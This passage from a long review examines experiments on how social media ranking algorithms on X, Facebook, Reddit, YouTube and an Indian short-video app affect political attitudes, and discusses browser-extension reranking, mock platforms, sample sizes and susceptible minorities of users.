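Only about 1,200 people started on the chronological feed and so could switch the algorithm on. The researchers collected follow lists from 2,387 people, but these included only 556 from that group, fewer than half of it. In a sample this small, the gap between 11.7% and 8.0% amounts to about ten people.

Participants who began on the chronological feed had also chosen it over X's default. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. Random assignment makes the effect of switching the algorithm on credible for people like them, but their starting feed was not random, so the difference between the effects of switching on and switching off could reflect differences between the two groups. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each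 group to resemble the other in age, education and similar traits. They acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to it.

Because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of these users had probably seen it before, so the experiment does not show how it affects someone new to X. Celia Díaz Catalán, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), makes a similar point and adds that X's algorithm keeps changing, so the results could be different today. Walter Quattrociocchi, also quoted there, thinks the algorithm promoted whatever engaged people, which at that time happened to be more conservative content. If so, the same kind of ranking could push opinion the other way in another country or year.

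Compliance is harder to judge. In the final survey, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers had promised them $2.50 for using it and returning for the survey, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. A browser extension found 89% of the participants who ran it on the right feed, but it could check only the moments when they ran it. If fewer people complied than said so, the estimates for switching on probably understate the effect of using the algorithmic feed. Low compliance is a bigger problem for the null result from switching off, because switching off would appear to do nothing if people told to give up the algorithm often went back to it. The results were similar when Gauthier and colleagues included only people the extension had found on their assigned feed.

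Participants on X also knew which feed they had, because they had to select it themselves, whereas Nyhan and colleagues did not tell their participants. Knowing the assignment can influence survey answers, but it does not easily explain why only people who switched the algorithm on changed their answers, or why they began following conservative accounts.

### Separating the list from the mind

A researcher can also directly change what people follow. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, randomly offered American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The offers changed the slant of the news sites users visited. Outlets from the opposing side made people less negative about the opposing party, but Levy found no effect on political opinions. On X, by contrast, opinions changed but affective polarization did not. Levy also found that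 Facebook's algorithm was less likely to show people posts from outlets on the opposing side, even when they had subscribed. Changes to a follow list can therefore prolong an effect, but the ranking still influences how much of the list a person sees.

To test whether an effect like the one on X depends on the accounts people started following during the experiment, researchers could add another stage. After participants had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, researchers would return them all to the chronological feed and, with permission, restore the original follow lists of a randomly chosen half. They would also keep surveying a group that had never switched. Suppose that two months later, participants who kept their new follows were still 0.10 SD more conservative than the group that never switched, while those with restored lists no longer differed from that group. This would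 suggest that the new follows were sustaining the effect. If both halves were still 0.10 SD more conservative, the change would have outlasted the accounts that may have caused it.

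## Reranking by browser extension and on mock platforms

The experiments on Facebook and Instagram needed Meta's cooperation, and the one on X could compare only the two feeds that X offered. With a browser extension, researchers can test rankings that no platform offers, on people's own accounts and without the company's help. For more control, they can build a mock version of the platform and decide everything that appears on it.

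### How an extension changes a feed

When someone opens X in a browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order in which they arrive. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe an extension that changes the order before the page displays it:

1. The extension intercepts X's reply, typically 35 posts, and sends it to the researchers' server.
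2. A small language model picks out the posts about politics or social issues, which takes about half a second.
3. A larger model, GPT-3.5, checks each of these for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties.
4. The server counts the features, treats any post with at least four as hostile, and reorders the batch.
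5. The extension hands the new order to the page, which displays it as usual.

The server moves a hostile post down by its position times its number of features times ten. A post in third place with five features drops by 3 × 5 × 10 = 150 places. The post stayed in the feed, but few people would have scrolled far enough to reach it, since the average participant saw 158 posts a day.

This process delays the feed by about three seconds when it first opens. Because a delay could itself change how people use X, the control groups' posts were also sent to the server and returned in their original order.

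### Hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues tested the extension in July and August 2024 on Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and had at least 5% political posts in their feeds. The extension changed nothing for the first three days, then spent seven days moving hostile posts down in one experiment and up in the other. Including control groups, 727 participants finished one experiment and 529 finished the other. Each experiment needed its own control group because the extension also placed short surveys in the feed next to where a hostile post had been or would have been, and these locations differed between the experiments.

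Moving posts up is harder than moving them down, because an extension has only the posts that X sends it. The researchers therefore borrowed hostile posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

The table compares each treated group with its own control group. Warmth and emotions are on scales from 0 to 100.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts moved up |
|---|---|---|
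| Hostile posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked the day after | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All the differences in warmth and emotion are statistically significant, but their 95% intervals are wide. The interval for the first day-after effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Two separate experiments moved warmth in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is more persuasive than the significance tests. The effects were similar in size even though one experiment changed exposure about four times as much as the other, perhaps because the server chose the borrowed posts from the 100 most hostile ones available.

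Most participants (74.2%) said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience, so probably few of them guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The treatments had no significant effect on visits, likes, reposts or time spent on X.

The published version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), summarizes the result as a shift of two points. Its data include participants' warmth towards their own party before the experiment but not afterwards. The experiment therefore measured the change in only one side of affective polarization, and the gap between participants' warmth towards the two parties could have changed by more or less than two points.

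The emotional effects did not appear in the survey the day after, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that they were probably short-lived. But that survey asked a different question, how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all the time". Answers on that scale could miss a difference of 5 points out of 100 in how angry someone felt at a given moment. Piccardi and colleagues found no effect on feeling calm or excited with either question.

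### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the experiment by Stray and colleagues, extended the technique to Facebook and Reddit as well as X and let the server add and remove posts. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025. Three of the five new rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the organizers chose the other two. The table shows each ranking's effect, compared with the platforms' usual feeds, on the polarization index and on time spent on X. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

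| Ranking | What it did | Polarization (SD) | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy stereotypes of the parties | −0.020 | +0.36* |
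| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | −0.011 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | +0.19 |
| All five together | | −0.027* | +0.32* |

The combined effect on polarization was very small. The gap on the feeling thermometer, which averaged about 40 points, shrank by 1.5 points, significant only at the 10% level. Stray and colleagues point out that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own, but neither change was significant by itself.

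The researchers had named ten primary outcomes in advance, and the effect on the polarization index would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing that many. But they had designed four of the five rankings specifically to reduce polarization, and all five estimates show a reduction. The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues also makes a real effect more plausible.

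Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even the ranking that added news did not improve scores on a quiz about recent headlines. General trust in other people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100.

The extra 0.32 minutes a day on X is about a tenth of participants' average time there. Use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and use of Reddit by 0.20. This is some evidence that a platform can adopt a less divisive ranking without losing its users' attention, but the extension recorded only browser use, and participants' use of the phone apps may also have changed.

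### From 17,095 installations to 3,739 final surveys

More than 250,000 people began the screening questionnaire, and recruitment cost over $400,000. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and were included in the analysis, and 3,739 answered the final survey.

The extension left everyone's feed in its original order for at least 14 days after they signed up, so the people who removed it in the first week had not yet seen a new ranking. Their departure makes the sample less typical but can't have made the treated and control groups differ. Later losses could have, because by then the groups had different feeds. Just over half of the 9,386 participants answered at least one of the two later surveys. The response rates of the treated and control groups differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but different kinds of people could still have left each group.

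The estimate was similar for everyone who kept the extension for two days (−0.027 SD) and for those who kept it for two weeks (−0.025). Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before treatment, it was −0.015 and not significant. When the researchers excluded only people who had used X for more than five minutes a week, the estimate was −0.027. Heavy users of X therefore do not account for the result, but the experiment can't show whether the new rankings would affect people who never use X.

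### Beyond the browser

A browser extension does not change what people see in phone apps, where most social media use takes place. Stray and colleagues accepted only people who said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. Suppose a participant sees 40% of her posts on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of posts reranked, an effect of 0.027 SD would become about 0.07 SD if the extension's ranking also applied on her phone. This estimate is a guess, because nobody has tested that treatment and people may read differently on a phone.

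Other people's feeds also stay the same, so a participant's friends keep sharing what the old ranking shows them. As in the experiments on Meta's platforms, the design can't measure how a ranking affects what people write. Stray and colleagues expect a ranking to reduce polarization more if a platform adopts it for everyone, because writers would then have an incentive to write more constructive posts.

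A simulation can at least show why effects on a whole network might differ from effects on individuals. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) modelled the switch to a chronological feed that Gauthier and colleagues had tested on X. Debate in the simulated network became less segregated, although the experiment had found no effect on individuals' partisanship or affective polarization. The findings are compatible because segregation is a property of the network and can fall without anyone feeling differently about the other party.

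An extension also leaves the platform's own recommender running. If the extension moves hostile posts out of sight, the participant stops clicking on them, and X's recommender may start sending her fewer. Part of the measured effect may come from X's response to the new ranking. Luo and colleagues calculate that the sleep campaign on the Chinese short-video platform directly altered at most one in 400 of a viewer's daily recommendations. Its effects on use still lasted for weeks, and extensions change far more of the feed than that. This matters for researchers who want to know what a particular set of posts does, because by the third month the two groups may be getting different posts from X before the extension reranks them. It hardly matters for people reading X, who get the combined result either way.

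### An imitation of YouTube

On a mock platform, researchers choose every item and every recommendation, and no outside recommender learns from the participants. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with a total of 8,883 participants.

Each of the first three experiments covered either gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched on the balanced version of the site, and three did on the slanted version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Sessions lasted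 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions on the policy about a week before the session and again right after it.

Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often on the slanted version than on the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. The change in which videos were available is enough to explain these shifts, without any growing taste for one side, because picking at random would have produced a similar shift. After a liberal opening video, someone picking at random on the slanted version has a 75% chance of choosing another liberal one. For the second choice, the chance is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%, because a conservative pick reverses the slant of the next four recommendations. The average over four choices is 62%, or 12 points above the 50% expected on the balanced version.

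Liu and colleagues combined the policy questions into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Attitudes hardly moved, and most estimates were not significant. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where the slanted version made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

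The opening video had a clearer effect. On the slanted version, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This makes the null results more informative, because it shows that the videos could change people's views and that the questions could detect the change.

In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose which videos they watched. Some watched a sequence that became steadily more extreme, and others watched a sequence that stayed at the same level. The increase in extremity made no detectable difference to their views on the minimum wage.

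This control limits what the experiments can show. The participants had no viewing history on the site, so the recommendations were not personalized, and they watched videos on a subject they had not picked. The experiments provide little evidence about what happens to someone who follows recommendations for two years. Liu and colleagues reply that persuasion experiments are usually much shorter, with a median exposure of 101 seconds in the studies they reviewed. That is a fair answer to the objection that a 23-minute session is too short to change any opinion, but the popular claim about YouTube concerns months of watching. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

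Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Outer Limits*, propose a compromise between an extension and a mock platform. Their system places posts written by researchers inside the real interface of Old Reddit, an earlier design of the site, and keeps participants' votes and comments from reaching Reddit. When they tested how convincing this was with 219 participants, they found no significant differences between types of post. The test could rule out only differences larger than about half a standard deviation, so people might still notice something odd about the added posts.

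### How far an arrangement moves clicks

Extensions can also measure how much influence a platform has over what people click. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built an extension called Powermeter that rearranged Google and Bing search results. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, producing about 57,000 queries. For each search, Powermeter picked an arrangement at random.

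Moving Google's first result down one place reduced its clicks by 42%, so if 50 in 100 searchers would have clicked on it in first place, only 29 would click on it in second. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes above the result, its clicks fell by 66%.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these figures to estimate performative power, a measure of how much a platform can influence people through its algorithm:

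performative power = the largest value, over all alternative rankings *a*, of the average over users of |outcome under the present ranking − outcome under *a*|

The definition takes the largest effect among all the alternatives, so testing one of them gives a lower bound. *Performative Power* (2022) derives such a bound from earlier research on search advertisements. Showing an advertisement in the first slot instead of the second brought in 0.0048 more clicks per showing, an increase of 21%, so the platform's power over clicks is at least 0.0048. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds the condition that the ranking one person gets must not affect what another person does. That condition would often fail on a social network, where people share what they see.

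According to Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, position would have no effect if stable preferences alone determined clicks. But an effect of position does not show that preferences were unstable. A searcher who wants a recipe for lentil soup may read from the top and stop at the first decent one. Reversing the order changes her click, even though she wants the same soup and would rate each recipe the same as before. Since the extension chose the arrangement separately for each search, a gradual change in anyone's taste can't explain the 42%.

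The measure could still be useful for studying taste, because the formula allows outcomes other than clicks. Nobody has yet used a person's ratings of the same forty tracks after six months as the outcome, but performative power would then measure how far a service could change what its listeners like.

### Attitudes measured during treatment

Piccardi and colleagues asked their final questions the day after the experiment, so they did not test whether the extra warmth lasted beyond that day. Moving hostile posts down had a smaller effect the next day (2.11 points) than in the feed (3.24 points), although the ranges overlap and the questions appeared in different settings.

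The longer experiment does not show whether the changes outlast the new rankings. Stray and colleagues gave the final survey from 10 to 20 January 2025 and did not begin removing the extension until February, so participants still had the new rankings when they answered. By then, most treated participants had used one for three to four months. The researchers call the changes sustainable because a platform could run such a ranking indefinitely. That is a reasonable claim about policy, but a change that lasts only as long as the ranking does is weaker evidence of a new preference. A person may feel warmer towards Republicans in January because she has seen fewer insults that week, and feel as she did before once the insults return.

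A follow-up period after the reranking ended would have helped distinguish the two. On 10 January, 5,294 people still had the extension installed. The researchers could have returned all of them to the platforms' own rankings and repeated the thermometer questions in March. Even then, they would have had to account for new follows and any effect of three or four months of altered clicks on the platforms' rankings before attributing a remaining gap to a change in the people themselves.

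### Existing rankings and possible ones

The experiment that moved hostile posts down comes closest to measuring the effect of a deployed ranking. Its control group saw X's real feed, which in the summer of 2024 left participants about two points colder towards the other party than the same feed with hostile posts moved down. The experiment doesn't show that X's algorithm made people colder than a chronological feed would have, because the accounts they followed may have posted just as much hostility. Piccardi and colleagues think that ranking by engagement probably amplifies hostile posts, since political posts got more engagement than others. But among political posts, the hostile ones got no more engagement than the rest.

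Moving hostile posts up tests a feed that X did not offer, and the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are also proposals. Their small effects show that the feeds of late 2024 could have been improved somewhat. Another ranking might have reduced polarization more, or increased it. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* reports that Piccardi's team is working on rankings meant to improve mental health and has released its code, so other groups can test more alternatives without asking a platform.

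Neither version of the site built by Liu and colleagues used YouTube's own ranking. They deliberately made the slanted version more one-sided than the recommendations they had collected from YouTube, which also did not tend to become more extreme from one video to the next. If even that slant barely changed opinions in a single sitting, YouTube's milder recommendations are unlikely to change most people's views on the minimum wage in half an hour.

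## Small averages and large effects in a few users

Most of the experiments on political attitudes found average effects close to zero. An average of 0.03 SD, roughly the reduction in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, could mean that every user moved by that much, or that one user in twenty moved by 0.6 SD and nobody else moved.

Detecting the average effect of 0.03 takes about 17,400 people per group, by the earlier formula of about 16/*d*² (15.7/*d*² before rounding). Detecting the effect of 0.6 among the susceptible users takes only 44 of them per group. A random sample of about 880 people would contain that many, but the researcher has to know in advance which users are susceptible.

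### Why a susceptible minority is hard to see

A large change in a few people increases the variance of the results only slightly. If the outcome's variance is 1 and the susceptible users start out like everyone else, raising the scores of one person in twenty by 0.6 adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.6², or 0.017, to the variance. If scores are normally distributed, detecting this 1.7% increase would take about 109,000 people per group, six times as many as detecting the change in the average.

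The variance can also stay the same, as it does if susceptible users start 0.3 SD below everyone else and the ranking moves them to 0.3 SD above.

Quantile effects compare the two groups at the same rank, such as the 95th percentile of each. In the example where susceptible users start out like everyone else, the 5th percentile rises by about 0.02 SD, the median by 0.03 and the 95th percentile by 0.05. All three are far below 0.6 SD because the people who moved are scattered among far more people who didn't. Detecting the shift at the 95th percentile would take over 30,000 people per group. The method works better when the people who move were already near one end of the scale, but even then a higher 95th percentile doesn't show that the same people are still there.

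Gauthier and colleagues made a similar inference from their experiment on X. Among criticisms of the investigations into Trump, switching the algorithm on had a larger effect on those that fewer people in the control group endorsed, which they take as a sign that the effect was concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. That fits the stronger effects among Republicans and independents. But they asked about the investigations only at the end, so they can't tell from these answers how loyal anyone was beforehand.

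### Searching for the right group

The simplest approach is to name a subgroup before seeing the results, but the researcher may name the wrong one. If only half the people in the subgroup are susceptible, its average effect falls from 0.6 to 0.3 SD, and the experiment needs 174 of its members in each arm instead of 44.

Testing many subgroups produces false positives. If a ranking affects nobody, 20 independent tests at the 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. Nyhan and colleagues made 272 subgroup estimates on Facebook and could have expected about 14 false positives without a correction. Correcting for 20 tests raises the required sample size from 44 people per group to 83, so a study that tests enough subgroups to include the affected one may have too few people in it to detect the effect.

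Subgroups that reach statistical significance tend to look more affected than they are. With 44 people per group, a difference must be at least 0.42 SD to be significant. A true effect of 0.1 SD can reach significance only if chance makes it look more than four times as large, and a repeat of the experiment will probably find a much smaller effect.

A causal forest automates the search. It consists of many decision trees, each of which divides participants by recorded traits, such as age and then hours of use, into the groups between which the treatment's effect differs most. Each tree typically uses half of its data to choose the divisions and the other half to estimate the effects, so that chance differences in the first half don't bias the estimates. The forest then averages the trees' estimates to predict an effect for each person.

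The sample limits what the method can find. About 1,200 people took part in the half of the X experiment that switched the algorithm on. If one in twenty were susceptible, that would be 60 people, or 30 in each group, and splitting the data would leave 15 in each. Even a tree that found exactly the right people would estimate the effect on them with a standard error of 0.37 SD. The forest also can't find susceptible users if nothing in the survey sets them apart.

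Oversampling heavy users helps only if they are more susceptible than other users. If one heavy user in four is susceptible, instead of one in twenty, the average effect among heavy users is 0.15 SD and the experiment needs about 700 people per group instead of 17,400.

### Effects estimated one person at a time

Another approach is to measure each person often enough to estimate the effect on that person. Psychologists have done this with social media use and well-being, though not with rankings and taste. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues questioned adolescents six times a day for a week in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020). After passive use, such as scrolling, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and 44% felt no different.

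van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, followed 479 Dutch adolescents for 100 days. Every evening, participants reported their time on their most-used platforms and how happy they had felt. The model compared each person's heavier days with her own lighter ones, allowing for how she had felt the day before, so lasting differences between people could not produce the result. On a standardized scale, the average effect on happiness was −0.08. The researchers counted anything below −0.05 as negative and anything above 0.05 as positive, which gave 64% of adolescents a negative effect, 11% a positive one and 24% little or none.

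Noise can produce percentages like these even if every adolescent reacts the same way. Participants completed an average of 92 diaries, so an estimate from one person's diaries alone would have a standard error of about 0.10, twice the cut-off. If every adolescent had the same true effect of −0.08, 61% of such estimates would be classed as negative, 11% as positive and 28% as neither. Van der Wal and colleagues used a model that pulls individual estimates towards the average, which removes some of the noise, so the variation they found is probably not all chance. The labels are still unreliable for any one person. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an unhappy day may lead to more scrolling.

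A label for how social media affects a person should at least hold when researchers repeat the measurement. In *Changing or stable?*, Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) estimated these effects for 297 adolescents in two three-week periods about six months apart. Each person's average happiness was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.73 between the periods. The estimated effects of social media were much less stable, with correlations of 0.11 for happiness, 0.25 for self-esteem and 0.05 for closeness to friends.

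Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects on individuals changed substantially between the two periods. Real change is plausible because a Covid lockdown fell between them, but noisy estimates would also produce a weak correlation. Either way, a service that labelled someone susceptible in November would have little reason to rely on that label in June.

To establish cause, a service could randomly switch each user's ranking from week to week. By the formula above, though, detecting an effect of 0.6 of a person's own week-to-week SD would take 44 weeks under each ranking. Weekly switching also works best for effects that fade quickly, so it is poorly suited to measuring changes in taste. If a month of one ranking changes what a listener likes, the change carries over into the weeks under the other ranking, and the comparison understates it.

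### Extremist channels and the people who watch them

Any method can find susceptible users only if they take part. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tried to recruit such users by surveying 4,000 Americans, including extra people who had expressed strong racial and gender resentment in 2018 and extra heavy users of YouTube. They then offered to pay respondents with a suitable browser to install an extension that recorded their browsing and the recommendations YouTube showed them.

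| Sample | Surveyed | Installed the extension | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationally representative | 2,000 | 778 | 39% |
| High resentment | 1,000 | 97 | 10% |
| Heavy YouTube users | 1,000 | 306 | 31% |

Browser choice may explain part of the gap, but the people of most interest were a quarter as likely as the national sample to end up in the data. If the same were true of the susceptible 5% of users, they would make up 1.3% of a volunteer sample, and the average effect measured in that sample would drop from 0.03 to 0.008 SD. Weighting can correct for a group's smaller share of the sample, but we still wouldn't know whether the members who refused would have reacted like those who joined.

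The extension ran from July to December 2020. In that time, 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such videos. The 0.6% figure is imprecise because it is equivalent to about seven people in a sample of 1,181, and its 95% interval reaches 4.6%. For "alternative" channels, a milder category, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the viewing time.

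Resentment measured two years earlier predicted extremist viewing. Chen and colleagues' model predicts 0.08 minutes of extremist viewing a week for someone with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for someone with the highest, with a plausible range of 7 to 353 minutes for the higher estimate. Racial resentment predicted viewing on its own, but not once the model included hostile sexism.

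Most viewers of extremist videos had already shown an interest in them. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views. Outside websites and apps led to 47% of views, only slightly more than the 41% for ordinary channels. Links from fringe social networks such as Gab and 4chan preceded 9% of extremist views, a large share given those sites' small audiences.

Because the extension saved the recommendations themselves, the researchers could count "rabbit holes" directly, with a definition that became stricter in four steps:

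1. Following a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video: 7.3% of participants.
2. Moving to a more extreme type of channel by doing so: 5.4%.
3. Not subscribing to that channel: 4.7%.
4. Not subscribing to any channel of that type: 3.0%.

Chen and colleagues make no causal claim. YouTube could have introduced some participants to this material before the 2018 survey and increased their resentment. Anyone who followed a recommendation in 2017 and then subscribed would fail the fourth condition in 2020, so the definition excludes people the recommender may have changed most. The researchers treat their count as a lower bound for 2020.

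### Does rare exposure mean little harm?

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (*Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, *Nature*, 2024) draw the broader conclusion from findings like these that false and extremist content makes up a small part of most people's media diets, that a narrow fringe with strong motives seeks most of it out, and that public debate overstates the role of algorithms. They do not conclude that platforms are harmless. They think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the heaviest consumers, and they want companies to measure those users' exposure and run experiments on them.

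Scientific American reported that a commentary in the same issue called online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think. In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues reject the arguments that misinformation matters little because it is rare and that it does not causally influence political outcomes or behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026) reply in *Misinformation is a symptom* that misinformation should not be ignored, but that people's readiness to believe it reflects deeper problems such as polarization and mistrust.

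Stray and colleagues point out that removing bad content from rankings may achieve little on average because most users never encounter it. If 2% of users see such content and it moves each of them by 0.5 SD, the average effect is 0.01 SD, which few experiments could detect. On a service with 100 million users, 2 million people would still have changed substantially.

Knowing who sees the content does not show whose preferences it changes. Budak and colleagues reason that effects on attitudes usually fade, so they are more likely to build up in people who see such content often. Yet they also say these people already held extreme views, which leaves less room for change. Both points can hold if the harm is that the content encourages people to act on views they already hold, which would be serious but would not mean the content had changed their preferences.

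### The most changed or the most set in their tastes

Under the mere-exposure equation described earlier, the people with the most exposure can respond least to more of it. If each showing moves a person's taste a tenth of the remaining distance towards an item, someone at a distance of 1 moves by 0.1 and someone at a distance of 0.1 moves by only 0.01. A heavy viewer would barely respond to the next video, although earlier videos might have changed her more than anyone else. An experiment on her now would show almost no effect, the same result as if she had always had her current taste.

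*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) comes closest to separating exposure from effect on a working platform. An Indian app resembling TikTok, which Kalra calls TipTop, replaced its personalized feed with randomly drawn posts for about 2 million users from February to the end of 2023, while another 6 million kept the usual feed. The users had agreed to such tests in the app's terms of service but did not know they were in one, so people with extreme tastes could not opt out.

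Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users and ranked them by how much of their earlier feed was "toxic", meaning that Google's Perspective software rated it as rude or abusive. Before the experiment, Kalra registered a plan listing the traits that would be used to divide users. The table gives results for the first month.

| | Least exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts viewed with the usual feed | 10 | 38 |
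| Change with the random feed | +3 posts | −49% |
| Change in all posts viewed | No decrease | −23% |
| Change in toxic posts shared | No increase | −34% |

The most exposed users changed their behaviour most, but the experiment had also changed their feeds most. If everyone reacted equally to each post, the group that lost 19 posts would still show a larger effect than the group that gained three. Kalra therefore divided the percentage change in sharing by the percentage change in viewing. The result was 0.69 for the most exposed users and 0.08 for the least exposed, which suggests that the most exposed users were more responsive. But they lost toxic posts while the least exposed users gained them, and people may respond differently to losses and gains. The most exposed users also used the app less, so they had fewer occasions to share anything.

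Kalra interprets the results as showing that preferences are largely fixed. Sharing of toxic posts fell by less than viewing, and the most exposed users shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw. This is consistent with fixed tastes, but someone who likes to forward one toxic post a day will also share a larger fraction when she sees fewer, whether or not her taste has changed.

The survey provides more direct evidence. Among more than 8,000 users, political attitudes in the two groups were indistinguishable, and Kalra could rule out average differences as small as 5 percentage points. This is strong evidence against a broad shift but weaker evidence against a shift in a small minority, because if one user in twenty-five had changed her answer, the average would have moved by only 4 points. The most exposed users also reported spending more time on other apps, where they may have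 found similar posts.

A clearer test would give people with different histories the same change in exposure. Suppose a video service asks frequent viewers of heavy-metal videos, occasional viewers and new users to rate the same 40 clips. Within each group, it randomly assigns half to receive five extra metal videos a day for three months. It then returns everyone to the usual ranking and, some weeks later, asks them to rate the clips again. The test would need 88 people per arm in each group to distinguish an effect of 0.6 SD in one group from no effect in another. It should enrol people without asking for volunteers, as TipTop did, and keep surveying those who leave.

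If heavy viewers' ratings rose most, exposure would be having its largest effect on the users who got the most of it. If light viewers' ratings rose and heavy viewers' did not, heavy viewers' preferences would be more settled, unless they had already rated metal so highly that the scale left no room for an increase. Asking heavy viewers to choose between metal clips and other music they love would help to check whether the scale was hiding a change.

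The new users can show how a heavy viewer's taste formed. If the extra videos led more of them to choose metal from a fixed list, then some viewers whom recommendations don't affect today may once have been easy to influence. Adding exposure to extremist videos would be unethical, but a service could withhold recommendations of them from a random half of its new users and compare the two halves a year later.
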